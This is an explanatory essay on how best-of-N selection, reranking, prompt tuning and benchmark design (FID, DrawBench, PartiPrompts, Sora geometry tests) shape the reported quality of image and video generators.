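These figures apply only if the selector always recognises quality, and real selectors don't. Let ρ be the correlation between a selector's scores and true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If both follow a bell curve, a picture that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality only ρ × s standard deviations above average, because part of its high score is error. The gain from keeping the top 32 of 512 therefore falls from 1.97 standard deviations to 0.98 if ρ is 0.5, and to 0.59 if ρ is 0.3. A gain of 0.59 would put the typical displayed picture ahead of only 72 percent of unselected ones.

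*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check of the simple formula. It compared nine ways of having a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, choose the best of eight samples. It measured quality with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The selectors' rank correlations with HPSv2.1 ranged from 0.30 to 0.51, and their choices recovered 43 to 64 percent of the gain from a perfect selector. The formula predicts that this share should equal ρ, so all nine did better than predicted, by 7 to 19 percentage points. One likely reason is that a selector needs to be right only about the top of the ranking, while mistakes anywhere in the ranking lower the correlation.

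The selectors did worse when people supplied the ratings. On another set, with nine pictures per prompt, the same nine selectors recovered only 28 to 38 percent of the possible gain. The best of the nine pictures scored 0.62 points higher than a random one on a five-point scale, so the most successful selector gained about a quarter of a point.

Bhatnagar measured success or failure instead, counting a picture as correct if two automatic judges both passed it.

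| How the picture was chosen | Correct pictures | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 41.2% | none |
| Best of 16 by PickScore, a model of human preferences | 46.5% | 15% |
| Best of 16 by CLIPScore, a score based on CLIP | 47.2% | 17% |
| Best of 16 by a vision-language model answering one yes-or-no question | 58.8% | 51% |
| Best of 16 by a perfect selector | 75.6% | 100% |

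CLIPScore is the closest of these to OpenAI's method, and it achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement. CLIP may well have helped DALL·E more than that, since DALL·E's failures were often cruder and so easier to detect. Still, the perfect-selector figures for the DALL·E grid are better read as an upper limit on how much reranking could have inflated the model's apparent quality than as an estimate of how much it did.

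A better selector can improve results more than extra samples do. In *Keystone* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.73 on GenEval when CLIP chose the best of four samples, and 0.74 when Keystone's own scoring method chose the best of only two. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. A reader who knows only that an image was the best of four therefore knows little about how strongly the developer selected.

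Selectors also have limited ability to tell the best candidates apart. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model score samples from 1 to 10, and more than 80 percent of prompts ended with a tie for first place. For about 30 percent of prompts, twenty or more candidates shared the top score, which left the choice among them to chance.

### What happens as the number of candidates grows

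In the DALL·E paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues measured the effect of CLIP reranking on images generated from captions in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They used two automatic scores: the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently and the set is varied. Both improved clearly as the number of candidates per caption rose to 32, after which the returns diminished.

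This levelling-off is to be expected if quality follows a bell curve. The best of 32 samples lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 512 lies 3.04 above it. Drawing sixteen times as many samples therefore increases the gain by less than half, even with a perfect selector. Neither score measures the share of captions that DALL·E drew correctly, so the result can't be turned into a success rate. The rest of the paper uses 512 candidates by default, including in a comparison where people judged DALL·E's picture more realistic than that of an older model, DF-GAN, for 90 percent of captions. Because CLIP selected DALL·E's pictures, that figure is a result for the two models together.

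Newer measurements show similar flattening as the number of samples grows. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), the fast model SANA-Sprint scored 78.1 percent on GenEval with the best of four samples, 80.5 with the best of nine and 80.9 with the best of fifteen.

Selection can raise scores greatly when the selector is tailored to the test. *SANA 1.5* (2025) drew 2,048 samples per prompt and raised its model's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96. The same technique raised Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older and weaker model, from 0.42 to 0.87, which is higher than the newer model scored without selection. On prompts about position, the older model's score rose from 0.04 to 0.75, so a reader who saw only the chosen pictures would have thought it fairly good at a task it almost always failed without selection.

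The team trained its selector on pictures that the GenEval software had marked right or wrong, using prompts in the same style as the test prompts but not the test prompts themselves. The selector was therefore close to applying the test's own marking criteria, which makes the result a poor guide to what ordinary reranking achieves. Because people are good at seeing whether a cup is left of a plate, the result is a fair guide to what a developer can do with a patient employee who looks at every picture.

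Drawing more samples can also make results worse, because with enough candidates the winner may be the picture that the selector most overrates. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, call this "verifier hacking". When they picked pictures by an image classifier's confidence, the Inception Score rose, but the pictures became much less varied as the search went on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) documents that the quality of language models' answers rises and then falls as N increases, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the mathematics of extreme values to work out when the fall will happen. The formula with ρ can't predict a fall, because it assumes that the link between score and quality stays equally strong at the extremes.

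If a developer picks pictures with one model and grades them with a similar one, the grader will tend to miss the same faults. Bhatnagar had people check best-of-16 pictures that a vision-language model had chosen. They found 70.4 percent correct, while a different vision-language model passed 77.1 percent. The two figures nearly agreed for single, unselected pictures from the further-trained model, at 75.9 and 76.6 percent. This problem matters more for published scores than for a showcase, where somebody at the company usually looks at the pictures before publication.

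### Growing a cherry tree

Most showcases leave out how the developer arrived at the prompts. The Parti paper describes this in a section called "Growing a Cherry Tree". Yu and colleagues explain that their most impressive pictures are cherry-picked, and that many of the prompts also came from a long process of trial and revision. Someone tries a prompt, looks at the results, then makes the prompt harder if all the pictures are good or rewords it if none are. This eventually produces a "cherry tree", a prompt that yields pictures worth picking reliably enough. Because Google wasn't releasing Parti, the team drew a diagram of one such tree to give outsiders some idea of the process.

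The Parti figure has five rows of prompts, and beside each prompt are the best and worst of the eight pictures that the reranker placed highest. Parti normally drew 16 samples per prompt, so even the "worst" picture had probably ranked above half of the batch.

The tree begins with two simple subjects, a sloth and a van. The second row adds details to each, and Parti's pictures are still mostly good, although one of the worst shows a sloth with two books and a strange bow tie. More serious errors start in the third row, where one sloth has two left arms and another picture has no van.

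In the fourth row the team tried to put everything into one scene. The sloth now had a kilt, a cowboy hat and a quarterstaff, and the van was supposed to have a cityscape painted on it. When the team joined the two descriptions, they considered the best picture technically correct, but it didn't show the van, and the worst was a jumble. They then specified that the sloth was standing a few feet in front of the van. The pictures turned cartoonish, and even the best had the city in the background instead of on the van. Finally, they replaced the cityscape with flowers and got a strong, realistic picture that fitted the prompt well.

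The fifth row shows other attempts to fix the prompt. With the van and the word "photo" moved to the front, even the best picture lacked the sloth's quarterstaff. Dropping the photographic style fixed some of the perspective problems, but the city was still not on the van. An ink sketch with flowers worked in the best case, but in the worst case the cowboy hat was on the van and a sloth's arm was holding the staff.

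If Google had published only the flowery van and its caption, readers would have seen a picture that matched a long, detailed prompt, and would naturally have inferred that Parti could handle prompts like it. The diagram supports only the narrower conclusion that a skilled person can find a long, detailed prompt that works, after dropping the details Parti can't handle. The cityscape was part of the original idea, but it was dropped because Parti kept putting it in the wrong place.

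A prompt developed this way is also a biased test of other models. It has been revised to avoid Parti's weaknesses, while another model might have painted the city on the van easily and had trouble with the flowers. Anyone who tests a competing model on a showcase prompt is giving the first developer an advantage.

The paper's list of failures contains an even simpler example. The team asked Parti for "ten red apples" and counted the apples in the eight highest-ranked pictures from one batch. In order of rank, the counts were 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6. One picture in eight was right. Published alone, it would be a flawless demonstration that Parti can count to ten. With the other seven beside it, it looks more like a model that draws roughly nine apples and sometimes hits ten. (For five apples, the six highest-ranked pictures were all correct, so Parti did have some grip on number.)

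The reranker had put a picture with eight apples first, so a program that kept only the top-ranked sample would have shown a failure. A person counting the apples would have found the one success in a few seconds. Even if the eight samples were a random draw, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 53 percent, and these samples had already been through the reranker.

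### When best-of-N is a fair measure

There is a good case for judging models by their best samples, because many people who use an image model look at several pictures and keep one. Yu and colleagues expected designers and artists to push a model much as they had, and noted that some artists already described working this way. An illustrator who needs one cover picture and is happy to look at eight drafts loses only a minute or two on the bad ones. If each draft has a 20 percent chance of being usable, the illustrator has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one usable picture.

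A person is also a far better selector than most automatic ones. Bhatnagar asked people to look through up to eight samples per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium until they found a correct one. They succeeded for 79.1 percent of prompts, the same share for which a single picture from the further-trained version was correct. The comparison may have favoured the original model somewhat, because the same person judged a prompt's samples one after another. When both models produce the same number of samples, the further-trained one stays ahead, but automatic judges found that its lead in the share of prompts with at least one correct picture shrinks from 26.8 percentage points with one sample each to 11.8 with 32.

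Eight pictures tied with one overall, but the result depended on whether the prompt mentioned a position. When it didn't, people needed only about three samples to match the further-trained model. When it did, eight samples contained a correct picture just 52 percent of the time, against 92 percent for one picture from the further-trained model. Best-of-N fairly describes what a patient user gets, but it has to be measured on the kind of prompt that the user will write.

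The argument for best-of-N depends on the user drawing about as many samples as the developer did. Few people will look through 512 pictures to find a hedgehog in the right gloves, and a company that runs a model for millions of customers can't afford to do it for them. Best-of-16 in Bhatnagar's tests took 28.7 seconds of chip time per prompt, more than 16 times as much as a single picture. A developer making a showcase uses that time once per prompt, while a service would use it on every request, so samples picked from hundreds can be far better than what the eventual product will deliver.

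The gain from selection also depends on somebody choosing among the pictures. If a shop's software generates one picture for each of 10,000 products and posts them all without anyone looking, only the single-sample rate matters. The same is true of systems that draw a new picture with every mouse movement, because the user sees each frame as it is made.

The person choosing also has to know a good picture from a bad one. Anyone can check whether a picture shows ten apples. But when Parti was asked for the Great Pyramid of Giza, many of its pictures showed the neighbouring pyramid of Khafre, which people often mistake for it. A user who makes the same mistake, given eight drafts, might well throw out the correct one. The problem is much worse for medical diagrams and maps.

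Comparing two models on best-of-N is fair if both get the same number of draws and the same selector. Otherwise the result partly reflects how heavily each model's outputs were selected, as when the old Stable Diffusion beat an unselected SANA 1.5.

For some purposes, what matters is the chance of at least one bad picture. If 1 percent of a model's samples are offensive, a user who asks for eight drafts has a 7.7 percent chance of seeing at least one offensive picture, by the same formula as before. Showing more drafts improves the best picture but increases this risk, which a showcase of chosen pictures doesn't reveal.

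## Reading the benchmark results and caveats a developer publishes

A benchmark score leaves less room for selection than a showcase, because the developer has to run the model on a whole list of prompts and count the failures too. Google published scores for Imagen and Parti, but nobody outside the company could rerun the tests. A reader could still learn a lot by checking how Google had run them: who wrote the prompts, how many samples it drew and whether it reranked them, which rival models it compared against and at what settings, who judged the pictures, and how many of them it published.

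Saharia, Chan and colleagues reported Imagen's results in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, and Yu and colleagues reported Parti's. Each team used MS-COCO captions and a list of prompts it wrote itself.

| Result | Who wrote the prompts | Pictures per prompt | Rivals | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen on MS-COCO | People who captioned the photographs | One random sample | Other models' published scores | A formula |
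| Parti on MS-COCO | The same people | The top-ranked of 16 samples | Other models' published scores | The same formula |
| Imagen on DrawBench | Imagen's team, with some borrowed prompts | Eight random samples | DALL·E 2, GLIDE and two open models | 25 people per category |
| Parti on PartiPrompts | Parti's team, with about 7 percent from earlier papers | The top-ranked of 16 samples | A smaller Parti and an image search | Five people per pair of pictures |

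### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The formula in the table is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception v3 first turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The tester then works out the average of these lists for each set, and their covariance, which captures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score is

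FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

where m and C are the average and the covariance matrix of the real pictures, m′ and C′ are those of the generated pictures, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows when the two sets differ on average, and the second when they differ in how they vary. Lower scores are better. If a single number described each picture, the formula would reduce to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where s and s′ are the two standard deviations.

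Both Google teams generated pictures for 30,000 MS-COCO captions. These are the Parti paper's main "zero-shot" scores, meaning the models had not trained on MS-COCO, along with scores for two sets of real images for comparison.

| Pictures | FID |
|---|---|
| Random photographs from MS-COCO's training set | 2.47 |
| Parti | 7.23 |
| Imagen | 7.27 |
| DALL·E 2 | 10.39 |
| GLIDE | 12.24 |
| Real images retrieved from Parti's training data | 17.97 |
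| DALL·E | about 28 |

Parti's FID lead of 0.04 over Imagen is too small to mean anything, and it may come from reranking. Yu and colleagues reranked Parti's images with a second model, CoCa, while Saharia and colleagues didn't rerank Imagen's. Reranking had already improved DALL·E's FID on captions from the same collection.

Parti's smaller versions give some idea of how large a difference in FID has to be before people notice it. Going from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters improved FID from 8.10 to 7.23. In a separate test on other prompts, raters found the larger model's picture more realistic 56.8 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The FID gap between Parti and Imagen is less than a twentieth of the gap between these two versions of Parti.

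Scores also depend on the guidance weight, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Saharia and colleagues found that raising it made pictures match the text better but could leave them oversaturated and unnatural. Parti's scores were measured at a weight of 1.2, where 1 means no extra steering. A developer can use one weight for the benchmark and another for the showcase, so the score may not describe the model at the showcase settings.

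Scores that one team copies from another also call for caution. The Parti paper puts DALL·E's FID at about 28, but the Imagen paper, citing the same OpenAI research, gives 17.89. The difference between those figures is about 250 times Parti's lead over Imagen.

### Why real images scored badly

For the retrieved images in the table, Yu and colleagues searched Parti's training data, about four billion images, for the one whose content best matched each prompt, and used it in place of a generated image. This baseline is useful because a generator that can't beat an image search offers little except novelty.

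Parti beat the search easily on FID, with 7.23 against 17.97 (lower is better). The search returned real images, but FID measures how closely the overall statistics of a set of pictures match those of the MS-COCO photographs, not whether each picture looks real. Real images from elsewhere can score worse than artificial ones because they can differ from the MS-COCO photographs in subject and style.

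Repeated photographs also worsen the search's score. When the team searched MS-COCO's own training photographs instead, the score improved to 6.82, which was still worse than the 2.47 for photographs picked at random from the same collection. The search often returned the same photograph for similar captions, so 30,000 captions produced only 17,782 different photographs. In the one-number version of the formula, this repetition makes s′ too small. It probably also contributed to the 17.97, although the large improvement after switching collections suggests that the mismatch with MS-COCO mattered more.

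A more serious weakness is that the FID formula doesn't use the prompts. A model could assign every picture to the wrong caption and its FID would stay the same. The photographs that scored 2.47, the best result in the table, had nothing to do with the captions.

Raters compared Parti's images with those retrieved by the search for 1,000 MS-COCO captions. They preferred the retrieved image for realism in 54.8 percent of cases, and Parti's for matching the text in 55.2 percent. That is an impressive result for Parti, but a reader who had only the FID scores would have expected it to win on realism by a wide margin.

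Yu and colleagues themselves warned against relying on FID alone, calling one of their own results "a cautionary tale". On a set of longer descriptions, Parti scored 15.97 without training on that dataset, slightly worse than the 14.12 of XMC-GAN, an older model that had trained on it. But when the team compared the images side by side, they found Parti's much better in both realism and match to the text.

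The team also tried an automatic check that does use the prompt. A captioning model describes each picture, and a program compares the description with the prompt. On CIDEr, one scale for this comparison, random photographs scored 4.8, Parti 83.9, the image search 84.1 and the correct MS-COCO photographs 108.3. The check therefore detects irrelevant pictures but doesn't distinguish Parti's pictures from image search results.

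### DrawBench and PartiPrompts

Easy prompts can hide differences between models. MS-COCO captions, for example, mostly describe everyday scenes, such as "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil". Saharia and colleagues compared two ways of encoding the prompt for Imagen, which performed about equally on MS-COCO, but on harder prompts people preferred one of them in every category.

Those harder prompts were DrawBench, a list of about 200 in 11 categories, including colours, counting, positions, written text, rare words and misspellings. Raters saw eight random pictures from Imagen beside eight from a rival. They chose which set had higher quality and which better matched the caption, or said they had no preference. Raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2 for matching the text in 7 of the 11 categories, and for quality in all 11. Against GLIDE, Imagen won 8 categories for matching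 and 10 for quality.

Showing raters eight random samples is a good design, because the developer can't hide failures from them. It helps readers less, because the paper's appendix shows side-by-side pictures from Imagen and DALL·E 2 for only ten prompts. The raters' answers also don't give a success rate for either model, since a rater can prefer one set of eight even if every picture in both sets is wrong. That could happen with prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut", which the team says both models struggled with.

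PartiPrompts has more than 1,600 prompts, each labeled with one of 12 subject categories and one of 11 kinds of difficulty. For example, "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away" is labeled as an animal prompt whose difficulty is quantity. About a third of the prompts are basic or have only simple details. Five people judged each pair of pictures without knowing which model had made which, and the majority decided.

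| Full-size Parti against | Preferred for realism | Preferred for matching the text |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Parti with 3 billion parameters | 56.8% | 62.7% |

The search did much worse here than on MS-COCO, as expected, since few photographs show things like a toaster shaking hands with a microwave. The realism result is harder to explain, because raters had found the retrieved images more realistic than Parti's on MS-COCO, and the images on this list came from the same kind of search. Some may have been drawings or poor photographs. But raters had to choose the "higher quality" image, with realism as a guide, and may have marked a picture down for showing the wrong thing, in which case the two columns don't measure separate qualities.

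The breakdown by category needs even more care. The abstract category was one of those where the larger Parti did best against the smaller one, but it has only 46 prompts, so the margin of error on its percentage is about 14 points either way.

Neither row in the table involves another developer's model. The only outside generator that raters compared with Parti was XMC-GAN, on MS-COCO captions, and they preferred Parti about nine times in ten. Four of XMC-GAN's five authors also co-wrote the Parti paper. The team chose XMC-GAN because it had the best FID of any public model with pictures available for the same captions. That is a reasonable rule, but the large win doesn't help a reader choose between Parti and DALL·E 2.

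### Tests written by the winning team

The Imagen team wrote DrawBench and the Parti team wrote PartiPrompts, and each team's model came out ahead on its own benchmark. This can happen without dishonesty. People who use one model every day learn which requests it handles in an interesting way, and those requests come to mind when they write a test.

DrawBench may have had a more specific bias against DALL·E 2. One category of prompts came from a critical test of DALL·E 2 by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson (described in a later section), and another came from a Reddit forum about DALL·E 2. Saharia and colleagues describe both sets as "challenging". If prompts were called challenging because DALL·E 2 had failed them, the comparison favours any other model. Suppose two equally good models each satisfy half of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a list of the first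 model's failures, the second would still satisfy about half, and would look far better.

One of Imagen's larger leads was in a category of prompts that Google had borrowed from OpenAI's work on the first DALL·E. Imagen's team didn't write those prompts, but it did choose which ones to include.

Both lists were public, so anyone could read them for signs of favouritism and run them on other models, as Lee and colleagues later did. This is the usual reply to the charge of bias, and it defends the lists better than the original scores, which outsiders still couldn't check. Public prompts also become less useful over time, since later developers can train on them.

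Google could have run a better test itself by having raters compare Imagen and Parti on both lists, with the same number of samples from each model. Readers would have learned much more from that than from a difference of 0.04 in FID. The two teams were in touch, since Yu and colleagues thank the Imagen team for sharing nearly complete results before Imagen's release.

### Reading the caveats as evidence

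A developer has little reason to invent faults in its own model, so a specific admission is usually better evidence than a boast. Some admissions also change how a reader should interpret the showcase.

One caption on the DALL·E page described a hedgehog with a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. OpenAI warned that DALL·E succeeded less often with more objects and tended to mix up their colours. Suppose a model always draws the four garments in the four colours but pairs them at random. There are 24 possible pairings, so on average one picture in 24 is right by luck, or about 21 of the 512 samples that OpenAI drew for each caption. A perfect selector would put all 21 into the displayed grid of 32, making it about two-thirds correct despite the random pairing. CLIP was far from a perfect selector, but OpenAI's caveat is a good reason not to treat a few correct hedgehogs as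 proof of understanding.

OpenAI also warned that an equivalent caption often gave no correct pictures. This is harder to quantify because OpenAI didn't say how many samples it checked. If it checked all 512 and found no correct pictures, the success rate was probably below about 0.7 percent. If it checked only the 32 that CLIP picked, the other 480 may have included some correct ones.

Yu and colleagues went much further, describing 19 kinds of failure, most with pictures. Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but was mostly imprecise above that. Colours spread from one object to another, so baseballs turned yellow next to tennis balls. A request for a soccer ball flying over "a Lincoln" produced a statue of the president instead of a car. They also noted that WordsEye, a 2001 program that built scenes from 3D models, could handle counting, negation and positions precisely,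 though Parti far surpassed it in range and appearance.

The most surprising failure involved the reranker. When the team asked Parti for a plate with no bananas, it tended to draw bananas. It also produced some pictures without them, but the reranker placed those very low, so a user who saw only the top-ranked picture was worse off than one who saw all the samples.

Another admission weakens one of the paper's showpieces. The first figure presents Parti's image for a 67-word description of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as an example of how well the model follows long prompts. Much later, the team reports that when people asked the full-size model for van Gogh's style, *The Starry Night* dominated the results, while the smaller model's results varied more. The long description doesn't name van Gogh, but Parti may have matched it to a painting it already tended to produce. An equally long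 description of an unknown painting would have been a stronger test.

Developers also select which failures to publish. The team chose these examples because they were bad. Many came from low in the ranking, and the same batch often contained a good picture. Like a showcase picture, each example shows that a result is possible but not how often it occurs. The team's descriptions of frequency, such as "usually random" for left and right, are more useful than the pictures, even without exact numbers.

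A caveat is even more useful when a measurement supports it. Saharia and colleagues asked people whether Imagen's picture or the real MS-COCO photograph looked more real, so 50 percent would mean they couldn't tell them apart. Participants chose Imagen's picture 39.5 percent of the time overall, and 43.9 percent when the team left out captions that mentioned people. (These figures come from the paper's table; the text has 39.2 and 43.6.) Imagen must therefore have scored below 39.5 percent on the captions with people, which gives readers a rough idea of the weakness that Google's menu left out.

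### How developers label their pictures

Both Google teams labelled their pictures in 2022, but "non-cherry-picked" meant something different in each paper. In the Imagen paper it meant random samples. In the Parti paper it could mean the highest-ranked of 16 images, as chosen by a program. The label also covers only the choice of samples, not the choice of prompts. Imagen's page of "non-cherry picked" pictures uses nine prompts that someone had to choose from a list of about 200.

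OpenAI's recent announcements contain less information about picture quality than these papers. In September 2026, OpenAI called Images 2.5 "state-of-the-art" without giving a benchmark score. It said two groups of example videos highlighted the model's improvements, but the text doesn't explain how many attempts the videos took or how the company chose them. The November announcement of Images 2.6 has headings for faster work, animated GIFs, developer controls and pricing, but none for evaluation.

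Without scores, even simple claims are hard to check. In the September announcement, OpenAI wrote that Flare, the faster of its two new models for developers, produced higher-quality images than GPT-Image-2. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes Flare's quality as "comparable" to the older model's. Both could fairly describe a small improvement, but readers have no figure to check them against.

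It has also become harder to know how many samples were generated to produce a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web, generate several images from one prompt and develop a basic request into a more considered final picture. A caption that gives only the user's prompt may therefore leave out most of the steps that produced the picture.

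OpenAI is much more careful with safety results. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares the new models with the previous one on the same prompts, which OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images. The card reports how often such images got past the filters, tests the differences for statistical significance, and lists limitations, including possible errors by the automatic grader. OpenAI published no comparable figures for how good the images look or how well they follow the prompt.

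The safety percentages still need careful reading because they may rest on very few images. For sexual content, the share of prompts that ended with a forbidden image fell from 2.07 percent with the old model to 0.52 percent with Sunburst, the higher-quality of the two new ones. The smallest number of prompts that fits all the percentages in that category is 193, so the fall may have been from four images to one. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56 percent to zero, which fits a fall from one image in 39 prompts to none. Even with no failures in 39 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 9 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden images shown to users was statistically significant.

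## Measuring a model from its published outputs alone

Outsiders can't rerun a developer's benchmark on a closed model, but they can download the pictures and videos that the developer publishes and measure those. For example, they can check the spelling on a shop sign, or test whether a building keeps its shape as the camera passes it. Others can repeat the measurement because they start from the same file. However, the results describe only the outputs that the developer chose, so drawing conclusions about the model from them requires further argument.

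### Camera geometry in Sora's clips

In February 2024, the month OpenAI announced Sora, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested whether Sora clips from OpenAI's website obeyed the geometry of a real camera filming a solid scene (*Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency*). For comparison, they made clips of the same scenes with Runway's Gen-2 and Pika, two video generators they could run themselves.

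Suppose a camera films a church tower, moves along the coast, and films it again. From the first frame alone, nobody can tell exactly how far away a corner of the tower is. Each possible distance would put the corner at a different place in the second frame, but all those places lie on one straight line, the epipolar line. If the tower is solid and the camera is an ordinary one, the corner has to appear somewhere on that line. A single 3-by-3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, gives the line for every point in the picture. If x and x′ are the positions of the same corner in the two frames, each written as (across, down, 1), then

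x′ᵀ F x = 0.

Li and colleagues took pairs of frames 30 frames apart and used SIFT, a long-established algorithm, to find distinctive spots in each frame and match them between the two. They avoided newer matchers that use deep learning because those might be good enough to hide faults in the pictures. Many matches are wrong, so they ran a procedure called RANSAC, which fits F to a few random matches, counts how many of the others agree, repeats this many times, and keeps the version with the most support. They discarded matches more than three pixels from their lines. The keep ratio is the share of matches that remain.

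In Sora's clip of the Amalfi coast, SIFT found an average of 5,441 matches per pair of frames, and 3,857 were kept, for a keep ratio of 0.71. For Gen-2's version, 368 of 2,071 matches were kept, and for Pika's, 101 of 1,599.

| Scene | Sora | Gen-2 | Pika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalfi coast | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Art museum | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Big Sur | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gold rush | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
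| Minecraft | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Santorini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Sora's worst scene beat the best scene from either rival. When Li and colleagues compared frames further apart, Sora's keep ratio fell slowly, while its rivals' ratios fell sharply. They also built 3D models from the clips. The models built from Sora's clips were much better, partly because those clips were longer and showed each scene from more positions.

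The surviving matches had similar average errors for all three models (0.96 pixels for Sora on the Amalfi coast, 1.19 for Gen-2 and 1.25 for Pika). This is expected because RANSAC had already removed every match with an error above three pixels, so the evidence for comparing the models is the number of matches that survived.

The keep ratio detects a point that has moved off its line but not one that has slid along it, so it will miss some depth errors. A frozen picture would score close to 1. People, cars and waves would lower the score of real footage because they move independently of the camera. The measure therefore suits coastlines and galleries much better than crowded streets, and the six scenes in the table mostly stay still while the camera travels. Li and colleagues didn't run the same test on real footage, so we don't know whether 0.71 is close to what real drone footage would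 score.

### What the comparison establishes

The study supports the claim that Sora could produce clips in which a largely static scene stayed consistent as the camera moved, and that it could do so for at least six scenes. Retouching is an unlikely explanation, since an editor would have had to make thousands of points agree.

The study's results don't give a typical rate, because OpenAI had picked the clips and nobody outside knew from how many. The study also has less data than the table suggests. All its average match counts are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that each is an average over eleven pairs of frames. Eleven pairs are enough to describe one clip fairly well, but that clip is still only one sample of the model's output.

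The comparison with Gen-2 and Pika is lopsided because Li and colleagues describe no selection among the rivals' clips. For fairness, they also gave each rival the first frame of Sora's clip to continue from, along with the prompt. This is reasonable, since from the prompt alone Gen-2 might have drawn a foggy beach with nothing for SIFT to match, and the comparison would have reflected the difference in scenery. A good first frame also gives a model an advantage. But each rival had to animate a picture that another model had made, possibly with detail it would never have drawn itself, and the picture didn't show where the camera should go. Without a second set of clips that the rivals made from text alone, there is no way to tell whether the first frame helped or hurt them.

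Selection could explain the whole gap if Gen-2's results vary enough from draw to draw. Suppose 0.18 was an average result for Gen-2 on the Amalfi coast, and that repeated draws would follow a bell curve around it. If their standard deviation is 0.2, Gen-2 would need about 170 draws for an even chance of reaching 0.71, which makes selection a plausible explanation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, then 0.71 is 5.3 standard deviations above average and Gen-2 would need about 12 million draws, which makes selection an absurd explanation. A single draw gives no information about the spread, so the study can't show which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

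### Giving the rivals more draws

A fairer comparison would measure that spread. OpenAI published the prompts with its clips, so a tester could run each prompt 100 times on each rival, with seeds chosen beforehand, and compute the keep ratio of every clip. Running the whole set twice, once from text alone and once from Sora's first frame, would also settle the argument about the frame. Ten prompts and two rivals would require 4,000 clips.

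The result to report is how large N must be before the rival's best of N matches the published Sora clip. If c clips out of M reach Sora's score, the chance that a random batch of N contains at least one of them is

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 4 clips out of 100 reach 0.71, for example, the chance first passes 50 percent at N = 16.

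An N of 5 would mean that ordinary selection at OpenAI could have produced the gap. An N of 5,000 would be strong evidence that Sora was better, because OpenAI would otherwise have had to generate thousands of clips for each one it published. Showing that N is large takes many draws, however. If none of the rival's 100 clips reaches Sora's score, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, and at that rate it would have an even chance of reaching the score within 19 draws.

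Picking the best clip by keep ratio would favour clips in which the camera hardly moves, so the tester should drop any with much less camera movement than Sora's. People who don't know which model made which clip should also check that the winner fits the prompt. Even with those safeguards, the test would probably favour the rivals, since OpenAI's staff presumably chose clips for their overall look rather than their keep ratio. If Sora still came out ahead, it would be hard to attribute its lead to selection.

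More draws don't remove the advantage Sora gets from OpenAI's own prompts. Running Sora on prompts from Runway's showcase as well would address this, but only someone with access to Sora can do that.

### The same measures on newly generated videos

Researchers who can run a model avoid the selection problem by generating their own samples. The benchmark *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reuses two measures from the Sora study. One is the keep ratio at increasing distances between frames. The other is the number of elements in a 3D model built from the video, which falls when the frames don't fit together. The researchers applied these and 48 other measures to 120,000 videos from four downloadable models. Each model received the first frame and a description of a robot handling objects on a table, then generated the rest of the video.

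Wang and colleagues also scored correct videos, recorded in a simulator, by the same process, which gave them a baseline that the Sora study lacked. On the group of measures that includes the two from the Sora study, one of the models, CogVideoX, scored 2.43 out of 4, higher than the correct videos' 1.87. But when the researchers converted its videos into robot movements and checked whether the robot did its job, CogVideoX's score for task success was only 16.5 percent of the correct videos' score.

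A likely reason is that little happens in CogVideoX's videos, which had the lowest motion-quality score of the four. The camera in these scenes is fixed, so when the robot arm barely moves, there is almost no opportunity for error. More generally, the geometry scores were nearly uncorrelated with the other kinds of measure. Wang and colleagues identified the eight measures that best tracked task success, and none of them was geometric.

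This weakens one of the larger claims in the Sora study, that geometry can serve as a proxy for how well a video follows real-world physics (Li and colleagues). The result shows that a model can keep a scene geometrically consistent and still get wrong what happens in it, although tabletop robots are very different from drone shots of Santorini.

Some tests of geometry need more than a published clip. In *Orbia*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 720 test cases in which the camera leaves part of a scene and later returns, and evaluated 27 models on them. They checked whether objects from the opening picture were still in place, and whether things the model had invented along the way were still there on a second visit. Outsiders can't steer the camera in a showcase clip, so they can make these checks only if it happens to return.

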